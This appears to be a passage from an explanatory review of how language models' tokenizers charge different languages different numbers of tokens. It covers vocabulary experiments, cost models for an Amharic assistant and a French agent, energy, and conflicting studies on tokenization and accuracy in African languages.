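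Arnett and colleagues then let the vocabulary size differ by language. For each language, they fitted a curve to the token counts at the sizes they had already tried, used it to estimate the size that would produce a target count, and trained a new tokenizer at that size. The variance in token counts between languages was 85 percent lower than with equal vocabularies, so the typical distance from the average was about 60 percent smaller.

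This probably overstates the improvement somewhat. The comparison group contained 388 token counts for 97 languages, so it must have included several tokenizers per language, and some of its variance may come from differences between those tokenizers.

The predicted counts were closest together at a target of 69,000 tokens for the FLORES text, while English can be encoded in 52,000 or fewer. Some of the equality therefore comes from giving English a smaller vocabulary than it could use. For some combinations of languages, such as Telugu, Khmer and German, no choice of vocabulary sizes within the tested range produced the same count.

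### Superword tokens

The limit set by spaces disappears if tokens can cross them. A token that covers more than one word, such as "of the", is called a superword. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) introduced a two-stage method for learning superwords. Ordinary BPE first fills most of the vocabulary with tokens that don't cross spaces. Training then continues without that restriction, so frequent word sequences can fill the remaining entries.

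In the *SuperBPE* experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model with longer tokens did better than one with ordinary BPE on 25 of 30 tasks and used 27 percent less computation to run. Longer tokens could in principle hurt a model, since it does less computation for the same amount of text.

Arnett and colleagues applied the method to their other languages, reserving the last tenth of each vocabulary for the second stage. Superwords lowered the average token count at all six vocabulary sizes tested. At 262,144 entries, the share of spaces accounted for 11 percent of the variation between languages with superwords, compared with 25 percent with BPE.

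It is less clear whether superwords narrowed the gap between languages. The paper reports less variance among superword tokenizers at every size, but the difference is not statistically significant at the two largest. At each size, the tests also compare only 66 to 74 superword tokenizers with 97 ordinary ones. At five of the six sizes, the printed variance ratios would normally mean that the superword tokenizers vary more, so either the ratios are inverted or the claim of less variance is wrong.

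Combining superwords with a separate vocabulary size for each language looks more promising. Arnett and colleagues estimate that this would cut the variance to about a quarter of what it is with equal vocabulary sizes. Counts could be nearly equal at targets of 48,000 to 57,000 tokens instead of 69,000, so efficient languages would lose much less of their efficiency. Arnett and colleagues predicted these figures from fitted curves and did not train the combined tokenizers.

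### Adding French to an English vocabulary

All these experiments remove competition between languages. Serval measured its effect directly, with tokenizers that had to share their entries between English and French. He trained 50,000-entry BPE tokenizers on 48 million bytes of European Parliament debates, changing only the share of French in the training text. He then counted tokens in the 1,000 parallel sentences from Universal Dependencies.

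The French premium fell from about 1.82 with no French in the training text to 1.17 with 25 percent French. Repeating the experiment with different random samples changed the results by less than one percentage point.

More French brought little further benefit. As the French share rose from 25 to 75 percent, French token counts fell by another 2.3 percent, while English counts rose by 3.8 percent. The premium fell to about 1.10, but more than half of that drop came from the rise in English counts. At the French end of the range, the premium was about 0.75 because the tokenizer encoded English so inefficiently.

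The two ends of the range allow a rough estimate of the premium without any favoritism. Suppose French would take *s* times as many tokens as English on equal terms, and that favoring one language multiplies the other's relative count by *k*. At the English end the premium is *s* × *k*, and at the French end it is *s* / *k*. Multiplying the two removes *k*:

$$s = \sqrt{1.82 \times 0.75} \approx 1.17$$

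This assumes neglect hurts both languages equally, which may not be exactly true. Still, it suggests French would need about 17 percent more tokens than English even if neither language had an advantage.

A language's share of the tokenizer's training text also matters for languages other than French. Meister and colleagues trained models on 31 languages with a fixed number of tokens. When they left a language out of the tokenizer's training text, the model was typically trained on 18 percent less text in that language, mainly because the text took more tokens.

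However, when the languages with the least text for training the model received the largest shares in the tokenizer, the model became worse at predicting them, especially Tamil. Meister and colleagues suspect that there was too little Tamil text to learn useful vectors for the added entries.

### French text length and token length

Serval also split the French premium on commercial tokenizers into two factors:

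$$P(\text{French}) = \frac{\text{French characters}}{\text{English characters}} \times \frac{\text{tokens per French character}}{\text{tokens per English character}}$$

In the NTREX news texts, the French translation has 1.18 times as many characters as the English original. With any tokenizer, a text that takes 100 tokens in English would therefore take 118 in French if tokens were equally long in both languages. The tokens beyond 118 come from cutting French into shorter pieces than English.

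| | Tokens per character, French relative to English | Extra tokens from text length | Extra tokens from shorter pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tekken | 1.11 | 18 | 13 |
| o200k | 1.15 | 18 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.19 | 18 | 23 |
| Claude 5 | 1.23 | 18 | 27 |
| DeepSeek | 1.31 | 18 | 37 |
| Qwen3 | 1.32 | 18 | 38 |
| Llama 3 | 1.33 | 18 | 40 |

Text length thus accounts for more than half of the extra tokens on Tekken but less than a third on Llama 3. Serval calls the breakdown "accounting, not causal", because a tokenizer can also give a longer French phrase a single token. The factor of 1.18 is not a fixed property of French, because translations are often longer than their originals and the choice of translation matters, as with Câmara's two Portuguese versions.

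### How much each cause contributes

For French, the training mix can be the largest cause of the gap. In Serval's experiment, French took 82 extra tokens per 100 English ones when the training text contained no French, and 17 when a quarter of it was French. The mix accounted for about four-fifths of the extra tokens, and the language and its translation for most of the rest. The mix probably matters less in commercial tokenizers, since their builders surely include some French. Their vocabularies also have to cover code and many other languages, and the companies do not publish their training data.

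Script mainly affects how large the gap becomes when a vocabulary has few tokens for a language. French text can still be split into single letters and pieces shared with English, while Khmer text can take three tokens per character, as it seems to on Tekken. When a language has its own vocabulary, its script's extra bytes add few or no tokens.

The two experiments are compatible because they vary different things. Serval compared the same two languages while changing their shares of the training text. Arnett and colleagues trained each tokenizer on a single language and compared the languages. Most of the French gap disappeared when French received a reasonable share, but the premium stayed above 1, as the single-language results would suggest. Equal shares would therefore not produce equal token counts.

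## An Amharic customer assistant: price, waiting time and usable context

A bank that runs a customer assistant on a commercial model pays for every token the assistant reads and writes. In June 2026, Somide estimated the cost of such an assistant in English and 18 African languages using o200k, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5. At one million queries a month, the assistant would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic, an Ethiopian language with its own script.

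### From tokens to a yearly bill

In the model, the customer writes 1,000 words per query and the assistant answers with another 1,000. Multiplying 1,000 by the language's fertility *F*, its average number of tokens per word, gives the tokens in each direction. Somide sets the price at $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. A year has twelve million queries, so

$$\text{yearly cost} = 12{,}000{,}000 \times 1{,}000\,F \times \frac{\$2.50 + \$10}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$150{,}000 \times F$$

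Each additional token per word therefore adds $150,000 a year. The table shows the calculation for three languages. Text in N'Ko, an alphabet for the Manding languages of West Africa, has the highest fertility in the audit. The writing speed of 100 tokens per second is an assumption added here for illustration.

| | English | Amharic | N'Ko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per word | 1.22 | 8.97 | 10.87 |
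| Tokens for 1,000 words | 1,218 | 8,969 | 10,865 |
| Cost of reading one query | $0.003 | $0.022 | $0.027 |
| Cost of writing one answer | $0.012 | $0.090 | $0.109 |
| Cost per year | $182,669 | $1,345,279 | $1,629,681 |
| Time to write 1,000 words | 12 s | 90 s | 109 s |
| Words that fit in 128,000 tokens | 105,108 | 14,272 | 11,781 |
| The same, relative to English | 100% | 13.6% | 11.2% |

Answers account for four-fifths of each bill because the tokens the model writes cost four times as much as the tokens it reads. Somide also calculates costs for a health service with longer answers and a farming service with shorter ones. The dollar amounts change, but Amharic still costs 7.36 times as much as English in both, because the calculation scales questions and answers by the same factor.

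The waiting time grows by that factor too, because a model generates tokens one after another. At 100 tokens per second, Amharic would appear at about eleven words a second, which is faster than most people read, so a customer watching the answer appear might hardly notice the delay. It matters more when software needs the complete answer before it can continue.

The loss of context is harder to hide. Somide's farming service puts crop data, weather forecasts and market prices into each prompt, and only about a ninth as many words of this material would fit in N'Ko. The Amharic window is equivalent to an English one of 17,408 tokens. That is about four times the 4,096 tokens GPT-3.5 started with, although Somide calls it smaller.

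Somide's prices also need correcting. Somide uses $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which were the prices of the older GPT-4o. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 at $1.25 and $10. At those prices, both bills fall by a tenth, to about $164,000 in English and $1.21 million in Amharic, and the ratio between them stays the same.

### A thousand words in every language

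The first step has a more serious problem. Somide describes the workload as the meaning expressed by 1,000 English words. But multiplying 1,000 by Amharic fertility gives the tokens in 1,000 Amharic words, which carry more meaning than 1,000 English ones. Amharic attaches many articles, prepositions and pronouns to other words, so "for the house" is the single word *lebetu*.

The model thus leaves out the word-count ratio, which is needed to convert a fertility ratio into a premium. It overstates the cost of languages that express a lot in each word and understates the cost of languages that use many short words.

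Zulu and Sesotho, two related languages of southern Africa, show how arbitrary the result can be. Their grammar is similar, but "I love them" is written as one word in Zulu, *ngiyabathanda*, and as four in Sesotho, *ke a ba rata*. Somide finds 2.75 tokens per word in Zulu and 1.70 in Sesotho, and attributes the difference to Sesotho's simpler word structure, but at least part of it comes from where the two languages put spaces. In the cost model, the Zulu assistant is 62 percent more expensive than the Sesotho one.

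The missing factor does not depend on the tokenizer, which makes it possible to estimate it from other audits. For French on GPT-4's tokenizer, Petrov and colleagues counted 1.60 times as many tokens as in English on FLORES. Somide's fertility ratio for the same tokenizer and largely the same sentences is 1.39. French therefore uses about 1.15 times as many words as English. Applying this to the fertility ratio on o200k gives

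$$1.18 \times 1.15 \approx 1.36$$

which is exactly the premium that Serval measured for French on o200k with a different set of texts.

The same division for Wolof, using Serval's news counts, gives between 1.06 and 1.07 on each of the five tokenizers that both audits cover, so Wolof seems to use 6 or 7 percent more words than English. This agreement suggests that the estimate is sound even though the two audits used different texts.

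| Ratio to English on o200k | Fertility ratio | Token count ratio | Yearly cost by fertility | Yearly cost by token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.18 | 1.36 | $216,000 | $248,000 |
| Wolof | 1.52 | 1.62 | $277,000 | $296,000 |
| Zulu | 2.26 | 1.62 | $412,000 | $296,000 |

Zulu is almost 50 percent more expensive than Wolof under the cost model, although their token counts are level. The Zulu count is less certain than the other two because it comes from Câmara's audit of a single legal text, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

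That same text is the only source of Amharic counts among these audits, and its results are inconsistent. Dividing Câmara's premiums by Somide's fertility ratios should give about the same number for every tokenizer, but it gives 1.03 for GPT-4's tokenizer, 0.92 for o200k and 0.74 for Qwen. Amharic grammar makes a value below 1 likely. If 0.92 is right, the assistant would cost $1.23 million a year. If 0.74 is right, it would cost about $1 million, and its context window would be worth 18 percent of the English one instead of 13.6 percent. Counting the tokens in the Amharic sentences of FLORES could settle this in a few minutes.

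The model's estimates are probably also too high for Tigrinya, Xhosa, Shona, Kinyarwanda, Luganda and Oromo, all of which form long words. They are probably too low for Sesotho, and perhaps for N'Ko, since the Manding languages tend to have short words.

Somide acknowledges that word counts inflate fertility in languages such as Zulu and Swahili, but reports that the scripts rank in the same order when measured by characters or bytes per token. This consistency supports the finding that Ethiopic and N'Ko text needs by far the most tokens, but it doesn't correct a dollar figure that depends on the number of words.

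An audit can avoid the problem by counting tokens in the same document. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) did this with their programming lessons in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*. They found a premium of 1.56 for Bengali on GPT-4o and conclude that a 128,000-token window holds as much Bengali content as 82,000 tokens of English. They put Bengali at up to 4.5 times the English count on the Qwen2.5 and Mistral tokenizers, and at that ratio the equivalent would be about 28,000 tokens.

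### Text that stays in English

Real assistants also process standing instructions from the developer. These usually run to a page or more, often in English, and the software sends them again with every query. They cost the same whatever language the customer uses.

Suppose the instructions take 5,000 English tokens. Over twelve million queries a year, they add $150,000 to each bill, which brings English to about $333,000 and Amharic to $1.5 million. Amharic then costs 4.5 times as much as English instead of 7.4 times, although the dollar difference is the same.

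Prompt caching can reduce this cost. When many requests begin with the same text, the provider can store the model's computed state for that text, reuse it, and charge less for those tokens. Somide puts the usual discount at 50 to 90 percent. At 90 percent, the instructions cost $15,000 a year instead of $150,000.

| | English | Amharic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without instructions | $183,000 | $1,345,000 | 7.4 |
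| With 5,000 tokens of English instructions | $333,000 | $1,495,000 | 4.5 |
| The same, with caching | $198,000 | $1,360,000 | 6.9 |

Caching saves each service $135,000, which is 41 percent of the English bill but only 9 percent of the Amharic one. The main cost of the Amharic service is generating the answers, which caching does not reduce.

For Amharic, the cost model is not necessarily a lower bound on the penalty. Somide argues that it is one because long texts overflow the cache sooner, so languages that need more tokens benefit less from caching. But the word-count error and any shared English text both lower the true ratio, and these effects could easily outweigh that of a less effective cache.

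### A French agent crosses a price threshold

French text that takes 41 percent more tokens than its English equivalent costs 41 percent more in a single exchange. The percentage can be higher in a long conversation. Serval simulated an agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly while working on a task. At each turn, the agent adds new material and sends the entire history to the model again. The new material takes 5,000 tokens in English and 7,050 in French, based on the French premium of Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer.

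Resending the history makes the total cost grow roughly with the square of the number of turns. After ten turns, the model has processed the first piece ten times, the second nine times and so on, for a total of 55. After twenty turns, the total is 210. The dollar gap between French and English widens, but French still costs 1.41 times as much because every piece is longer by the same proportion.

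The ratio changes only because Google charges more per token for long prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens when the prompt has up to 200,000 tokens and $4 when it is longer. The French prompt passes that limit at turn 29, with 204,450 tokens. The English prompt reaches exactly 200,000 at turn 40 and passes the limit at turn 41. From turn 29 through turn 40, each French turn costs 2.8 times as much as the English one, because it has 1.41 times the tokens at twice the price per token.

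The dollar amounts here follow from Serval's assumptions, and the surcharges match the ones he reports.

| Total input cost after | English | French | French surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 turns | $4.06 | $5.72 | 41% |
| 40 turns | $8.20 | $17.40 | 112% |
| 80 turns | $56.60 | $85.64 | 51% |

The surcharge peaks at 112 percent just before the English agent also crosses the price threshold. It then declines toward 41 percent, while the gap in dollars keeps growing. If the limit were a context window of 128,000 tokens instead, the French agent would fill it at turn 19 and the English one at turn 26.

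Serval left caching out of the simulation, although most of each prompt is old text that a cache could cover. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, still counted toward the 200,000-token limit and doubled in price above it, the English agent would cost $1.18 after 40 turns and the French one $2.40. Caching would reduce the gap from $9.20 to $1.22, but the French agent would still cost 103 percent more. Before turn 29, it would cost 41 percent more with or without a cache.

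The simulation also assumes that everything in the history is in French. If four-fifths of it were code, search results and program output that would be the same for an English user, the overall premium would be 8 percent. The French agent would cross the limit at turn 37, and the surcharge would peak at about 29 percent. An agent that reads French contracts for a French law firm would be closer to Serval's figures.

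His choice of tokenizer adds some uncertainty because Gemini 3.1 Pro may not share Gemma 3's tokenizer. A premium of 1.30, for example, would move the French crossing from turn 29 to turn 31.

### What the extra tokens cost the provider

A provider can argue with good reason that these bills reflect work it does. A model processes a prompt's tokens in parallel but generates its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the hardware has to fetch the model's parameters and the stored state of the conversation so far. An Amharic answer with several times as many tokens therefore requires several times as many of these steps.

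Long answers can even raise the energy used per token. Servers save energy by handling many conversations together, so that one pass through the parameters produces a token for each. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes (2026)* explains that long outputs need more memory for stored state, so fewer conversations fit at once. Late in a batch, when the shorter answers have finished, a powerful chip may be serving only a few users.

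This also means that a token doesn't use a fixed amount of energy. The number of conversations handled together can change the energy per token several-fold on the same model. Estimates based only on token counts can therefore be far off, and text that takes 7 times as many tokens may use more or less than 7 times as much electricity. A French token premium of 1.36 to 1.58 implies 1.85 to 2.5 times as many attention operations, but Serval draws no conclusion about energy or waiting time from this because attention is only part of a model's computation.

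According to University of Michigan Engineering, a November 2026 University of Michigan study found that some widely spoken languages can require up to 15 times as much energy as English, and that the answers are often worse. The 15-fold figure is the upper end of the results, so it should not be used as an estimate for a typical language.

The factor of 15 is also larger than token counts would suggest for most large languages. The Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research found that token counts differed by at most a factor of 5 among the internet's twenty most used languages. If the languages behind the factor of 15 are similar to these, something else must contribute to it, such as longer answers or smaller batches. Models with especially poor vocabularies for those languages could also explain it.

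Another weakness in the provider's reply is that the provider chose the vocabulary. The same Amharic text takes 8.97 tokens per word on o200k and 3.04 on Google's Gemma 4, about two-thirds fewer. Text tokenized with o200k does require extra computation, but much of it results from a design decision that the customer had no part in and cannot undo.

Somide calculates that moving the Amharic assistant to Gemma 4 would cut its yearly cost from $1.35 million to $49,500, a factor of 27. Fewer tokens account for a factor of 3 and lower prices for a factor of about 9. Somide gives 6.4 for the price effect, but that compares only input-token prices, and most of the bill is for output tokens. A bank would also have to check whether the cheaper model answers its customers equally well.

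### Who pays

The first study to ask who bears these costs was *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023), by Ahia, Kumar and colleagues. They ran multilingual tests through OpenAI's paid service in 22 languages and compared what the same task cost. Speakers of many of the languages paid more and got poorer results. (In Somide's later comparison of African languages, the fertility ratio and accuracy were unrelated.)

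Ahia and colleagues also compared token counts with the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Languages that needed more tokens tended to belong to countries lower on the index, so the service often cost most where people could least afford it. This correlation is between countries and is weak evidence about the incomes of the customers themselves, who may well be banks and software companies.

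Part of that pattern has probably weakened since then. In Câmara's counts, Hindi, Bengali and Tamil lost most of their premium when OpenAI replaced its tokenizer, while Amharic kept about two-thirds of it. French speakers also pay a premium, so national wealth does not guarantee a low bill. Somide and Serval have updated the token counts and converted them into costs, but neither repeats the comparison with income.

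Somide adds the effect of exchange rates, since African companies earn local currency but pay for these services in dollars. The paper treats the Ethiopian birr's fall between 2024 and 2026 as a 70 percent rise in the cost of a dollar. It multiplies 7.36 by 1.7 and concludes that an Amharic service costs 12.5 times as much as a comparable English one did in 2024. This figure mixes two different disadvantages, because an Ethiopian company running its assistant in English would face the same exchange rate. The weaker birr makes both versions less affordable but doesn't change how much more the Amharic one costs relative to the English one.

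According to IT之家, the Coalition's report compares a startup in Bangalore with a competitor in Austin and notes that the Indian company may pay more for every prompt and answer. Here, too, language matters more than location, because the premium applies to an Austin company with Hindi-speaking customers but not to a Bangalore company that serves its customers in English. The premium gives businesses anywhere a reason to neglect customers who do not use English.

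Pratyush Choudhury, a co-founder of the Indian investment fund Activate, describes how a language that needs many tokens fills the context window sooner, a disadvantage that doesn't appear on the bill. An AI tutor, for example, uses that window to keep track of the mistakes a student has made and the explanations the student has already heard. IT之家 reports that he considers complete equality between languages perhaps unrealistic, but wants the large AI companies to justify lasting gaps and publish what equally difficult tasks cost in each language. Those figures would be more useful to a buyer than a token premium because they would include differences in answer length and failed attempts.

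Charging by a unit other than the token could also shift the burden, but the provider's computing costs would remain. If it charged the same for an Amharic answer as for an English one, the provider or its other customers would have to cover the difference.

If token prices dropped by 90 percent, the Amharic assistant in Somide's model would cost $135,000 a year and the English one $18,000. The difference would shrink from $1.16 million to $116,000, which could decide whether a small company can offer the service. The Amharic version would still cost 7.36 times as much, and for a company that serves millions of people on a thin margin, that ratio may matter more than the price of one answer.

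At current prices, moving the N'Ko assistant from GPT-5 to Gemma 4 would cut its yearly bill from $1.63 million to $175,000, almost entirely because Gemma's tokens are cheaper. On Somide's fertility figures, N'Ko would still cost 8.7 times as much as English on Gemma 4, and a 128,000-token window would still hold only about a ninth as many words in N'Ko as in English.

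## Accuracy in African languages: two studies with opposite results

Extra tokens raise the price of an Amharic answer. They could also make the answer worse, if the model learned less from Amharic text during training. Two studies have compared tokens per word with test scores in African languages. One finds lower accuracy in languages whose words split into more tokens, and the other finds almost no relationship.

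### How extra tokens could weaken training

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, which trains it to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Developers usually plan this stage in tokens. If a language with premium *P* gets a budget of *B* tokens, its text holds about as much content as *B* / *P* tokens of English. At a premium of 3, a budget of 10 billion tokens holds the content of about 3.3 billion English tokens. Each training sequence also holds only a third as much content, because developers cut the text into sequences of a fixed number of tokens.

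This argument holds only if the number of tokens limits training. For a language with very little text, a developer may well use every available page. A higher premium then splits the same pages into more tokens, without any loss of content.

In that case the extra tokens even give the language more influence, because training reduces the average prediction error per token. Suppose the training text contains the same story in English, at 1,000 tokens, and in a language that needs 3,000. The second version makes up three-quarters of the average, so the model adapts to it more. But much of that extra weight may be wasted. For example, every letter in the basic Ethiopic alphabet starts with the same byte, so a model learns almost nothing from predicting it.

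Small fragments may also carry little meaning. A model learns one vector for the token "house" from every sentence that contains the word, but a token that is only part of a letter appears in thousands of unrelated words, so the model has to infer the meaning from the combination of tokens. The average Amharic word takes about nine tokens on o200k, and few have nine letters, so many of these tokens must be parts of letters.

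### Fifty negative slopes

Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, tested 11 models on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in African languages. They used five subjects and 16 African languages. For ten of the models they could also compute fertility. They then fitted a straight line across the languages for each model and subject:

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b \times F$$

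A negative *b* means accuracy is lower in languages with more tokens per word. All 50 slopes were negative. Of these, 24 were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and 12 remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

The average slope was steepest in microeconomics, at 13.5 percentage points of accuracy per additional token per word, compared with 11.7 in geography and 3.6 in global facts. Fertility accounted for up to 52 percent of the variation between languages, but for less than 10 percent in 14 of the 50 cases.

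Fifty slopes in the same direction are weaker evidence than they seem because they all come from the same 16 languages. Models tend to score badly in a language with little training text, whatever the model or subject. If Wolof has high fertility and low scores, for example, it can make all 50 slopes more negative.

Lundin and colleagues wrote in their abstract for the AfricaNLP workshop in March 2026 that fertility "reliably predicts accuracy". In their revision of November 2026, they instead describe an association and report that only about half of the results are significant. They also acknowledge that languages with little training text get fewer vocabulary entries and therefore higher fertility, so the lower scores could come from the tokenizer, the lack of data or both.

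The results for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, also suggest that the tokenizer explains only part of the accuracy gap. DeepSeek R1 scored 15 points lower in the African languages than in English, and OpenAI's o1 scored 23 points lower. The other nine models scored 25 to 40 points lower. Yet DeepSeek's tokenizer is less efficient for these languages than OpenAI's. Somide puts its average African premium at 3.04, compared with 2.70 for o200k, the tokenizer Somide lists for OpenAI's o-series. The prompt may have widened the difference between the reasoning models and the others, because it told them to reply with a letter and no explanation. Reasoning models could still work through the problem first, while the others had to answer immediately.

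### Does doubling the tokens quadruple the training cost?

Lundin and colleagues also claim that a language with twice as many tokens costs four times as much to train on, because attention computation grows quadratically with the number of tokens. In what they call a thought exercise, they estimate that training Llama 3 70B cost $24 million for English and would cost $96 million at twice the fertility and $600 million at five times.

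But attention is only part of the work. Let *T* be the number of training tokens, *M* the number of parameters, *k* the number of layers, *d* the width of each layer and *s* the sequence length. The number of arithmetic operations in training is then roughly

$$C \approx 6T\,(M + k\,d\,s)$$

The *M* term covers the ordinary layers. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, and the step that adjusts the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. The *kds* term covers attention, in which each token interacts with the earlier tokens in its sequence.

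The size of the training text appears only in *T*, so doubling the tokens at a fixed sequence length doubles the compute. Quadratic growth occurs only if each sequence also becomes twice as long, and then only in the attention term.

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with a width of 8,192, and Meta trained it mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens. That makes *kds* about 5.4 billion, compared with 70 billion parameters. Doubling both the tokens and the sequence length would therefore multiply the cost by

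$$\frac{2 \times (70 + 10.7)}{70 + 5.4} \approx 2.1$$

The two terms would be equal only at a sequence length of about 107,000 tokens, and the factor would approach four only at much greater lengths. At a fixed sequence length, the figures of $96 million and $600 million fall to $48 million and $120 million. A developer with a fixed token budget would not pay more, but the model would be trained on less content.

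### GPT-4o in 15 languages

Somide compared fertility premiums on o200k with published scores for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that uses that tokenizer. The scores are averages over three tests. AfriMMLU is the same benchmark that Lundin and colleagues used, AfriXNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and AfriMGSM consists of school math problems. Seven of the 15 languages show the range:

| | Premium | AfriMMLU | AfriXNLI | AfriMGSM | Average |
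|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.54 | 76.8 | 71.5 | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| Hausa | 1.35 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| Zulu | 2.26 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 54.0 | 63.2 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 56.8 | 71.8 | 49.2 | 59.3 |
| Lingala | 1.48 | 60.8 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
| Akan/Twi | 1.57 | 41.8 | 55.8 | 27.2 | 41.6 |
| Wolof | 1.52 | 34.8 | 52.7 | 23.6 | 37.0 |

Across all 15 languages, the correlation between premium and average score is 0.039, with a p-value of 0.891. Amharic's premium is almost five times Wolof's, but GPT-4o scores 22 points higher in Amharic. A model can evidently become fairly good at a language that its tokenizer breaks into tiny pieces. GPT-4o might still have done better in Amharic with another tokenizer, so these results don't rule out harm from the splitting.

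Fifteen languages are too few to show that there is no relationship. The 95 percent confidence interval around the correlation of 0.039 runs from about −0.48 to 0.54. If the true correlation were −0.5, a sample of this size would produce a significant result only about half the time. Low statistical power is a large part of the reason for the null result, although Somide argues that the result is "not simply a power failure".

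Most of the information about high premiums also comes from one language, Amharic, which accounts for 89 percent of the variation in premium, measured by squared distance from the average. With Amharic included, Somide's figures are compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 4.5 points for each additional unit of premium. Without it, the range widens to between a loss of 13 points and a gain of 26.

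### Why the results differ

Both studies depend on the languages that AfriMMLU covers, so the choice of languages can't explain much of the disagreement. But the null result is sensitive to which languages are included. Without Lingala, Wolof and Akan, which have low premiums and very low scores, the correlation in Somide's table falls from close to zero (0.04) to −0.42, though this is still not significant with only 12 languages.

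Averaging three tests does not explain the weak correlation either, since the correlation is still only −0.06 with the AfriMMLU scores alone. The average does have problems, though. GPT-4o scores 32.7 for Lingala on AfriXNLI, which is no better than guessing among three answers and is odd given its score of 60.8 for Lingala on AfriMMLU.

A more likely cause is the difference between the two studies' fertility scales. Lundin and colleagues give 2.8 tokens per word for Swahili and 2.6 for Zulu, and describe Amharic as between the extremes. Somide's o200k figures are 1.87 for Swahili, 2.75 for Zulu and 8.97 for Amharic. If each additional token per word lowered accuracy by 11.7 points, as in the geography results, Amharic would score 83 points below Swahili on Somide's scale. GPT-4o's actual gap between the two languages on AfriMMLU is 20 points. Because Amharic's fertility is so high on Somide's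 scale, a straight line fitted to the data has to be nearly flat. In the middle of the range, where Lundin and colleagues place it, Amharic would hardly affect the slope.

The two results also conflict less than they appear to. Somide tested one model, and 26 of the 50 slopes that Lundin and colleagues report are not significant, so a single null result is unsurprising. AfriMMLU has about 100 questions per subject in each language, so each score has a typical error of five points, which makes a modest relationship hard to detect.

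Both studies also rely on fertility instead of token counts for the same content, so differences among the Latin-script languages partly reflect word length.

Training data could produce either result. If languages with little text have both more tokens per word and lower scores, the two will be negatively correlated even if tokenization does no harm. But a language with long words can also have plenty of text. GPT-4o probably saw more Zulu than Wolof, and the benefit of that data could hide any damage from splitting Zulu words into more pieces. Somide plausibly attributes the scores mainly to the amount of training text, but gives no figures for that amount.

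Somide also concludes that builders can choose a cheaper tokenizer without a predictable loss of quality. The data do not support this, because the comparison is between languages within one model. Changing the tokenizer means changing the model, and another model may be better or worse at Amharic for many other reasons.

### Taking training data into account

*How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, by Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020), made the link between tokenization and quality well known. They studied encoder models, which label or classify text instead of generating it, and compared a multilingual model with models built for single languages. Lower fertility went with better results, and fertility seemed to matter more than the amount of pretraining text. But the correlation with the amount of text became much stronger when they left out Indonesian, an outlier, so one language could affect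 their result as much as Amharic affects Somide's.

Some later papers treat the link between token counts and accuracy as settled. *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias* calls tokenization a key driver of unequal performance, though it measures only token counts.

In *TokLens*, a student workshop paper at the computational linguistics conference ACL, Chiu (2026) tried to account for training data statistically. He compared seven models' scores in 11 languages with several measures of their tokenizers, including fertility and the share of words kept as a single token. The table shows how many points the test score changes with an increase of one standard deviation in each measure.

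| Also taken into account | Fertility | Share of single-token words |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | −1.34 (p = 0.065) | +5.68 (p < 0.001) |
| Model size and number of Wikipedia articles | not significant (p = 0.14) | +4.31 (p < 0.001) |
| Model size and share of the vocabulary in the language's script | −1.89 (p < 0.001) | +5.16 (p < 0.001) |

The apparent effect of fertility on accuracy thus depends on how the amount of training data is estimated. Companies rarely publish how much text they used in each language, and the size of a language's Wikipedia is a rough substitute. The link between accuracy and the share of single-token words depends less on the estimate, but that share may also reflect the training data, since words that are common in the data are more likely to become tokens.

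Chiu also compared five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, which share a tokenizer and a data mix. For every tenfold increase in size, the English score rose by 34.9 points and the Hindi score by 25.8. The tokenizer keeps 64 percent of English words whole and 4 percent of Hindi ones. Across the 11 languages, the correlation between the share of words kept whole and the improvement with size was 0.91, or 0.78 after adjusting for Wikipedia. This comparison, which Chiu calls a controlled experiment, controls only for differences between models. English still has more whole words and, almost certainly, more training text than Hindi.

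*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) also finds that data outweighs fertility, but it measures a model's internal activity instead of its accuracy, specifically how strongly a pattern associated with the model's role as an assistant appears in each language. The pattern tended to be weaker in languages with higher fertility, with a correlation of −0.755. Once the analysis included each language's share of the web collection Common Crawl, that share had a significant effect on the pattern's strength and fertility no longer did. Fertility was still linked, though less strongly, to how closely the pattern resembled the English one.

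Studying one language avoids differences between languages. In *LAMB*, McCarthy (2026) compared 15 encoder models on Latin. One task was to find the names of people, places and groups. BERT-base-cased, an older English model, split these names into the most tokens, more than three per word. It still scored 66.7 out of 100, compared with 61.3 for ModernBERT-base, a newer English model. The score penalizes both missed and wrongly marked names.

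That comparison shows only that higher fertility does not necessarily mean a lower score, because the two models also differ in design and training. Comparisons between the Latin-trained models have a similar problem. LAMB's training text includes all the major public Latin collections, so it overlaps with the text used to train earlier Latin models. LAMB was also trained on more than 74 billion tokens, compared with 643 million for the earlier LatinBERT. A better score for LAMB could come from the additional text, the shared text or the tokenizer.

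### Complex words or too little text?

Research on word structure gives the budget argument some support. Agglutinative languages, such as Turkish, build long words from many parts, each with one meaning. In fusional languages, such as Spanish, a single ending can express several things at once. Language models tend to do worse on agglutinative languages, and an obvious possible cause is that long words split into many tokens.

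*Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) first confirmed the performance gap in 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages. Among models trained on equal numbers of tokens, those for agglutinative languages had higher perplexity, meaning they predicted new text less accurately.

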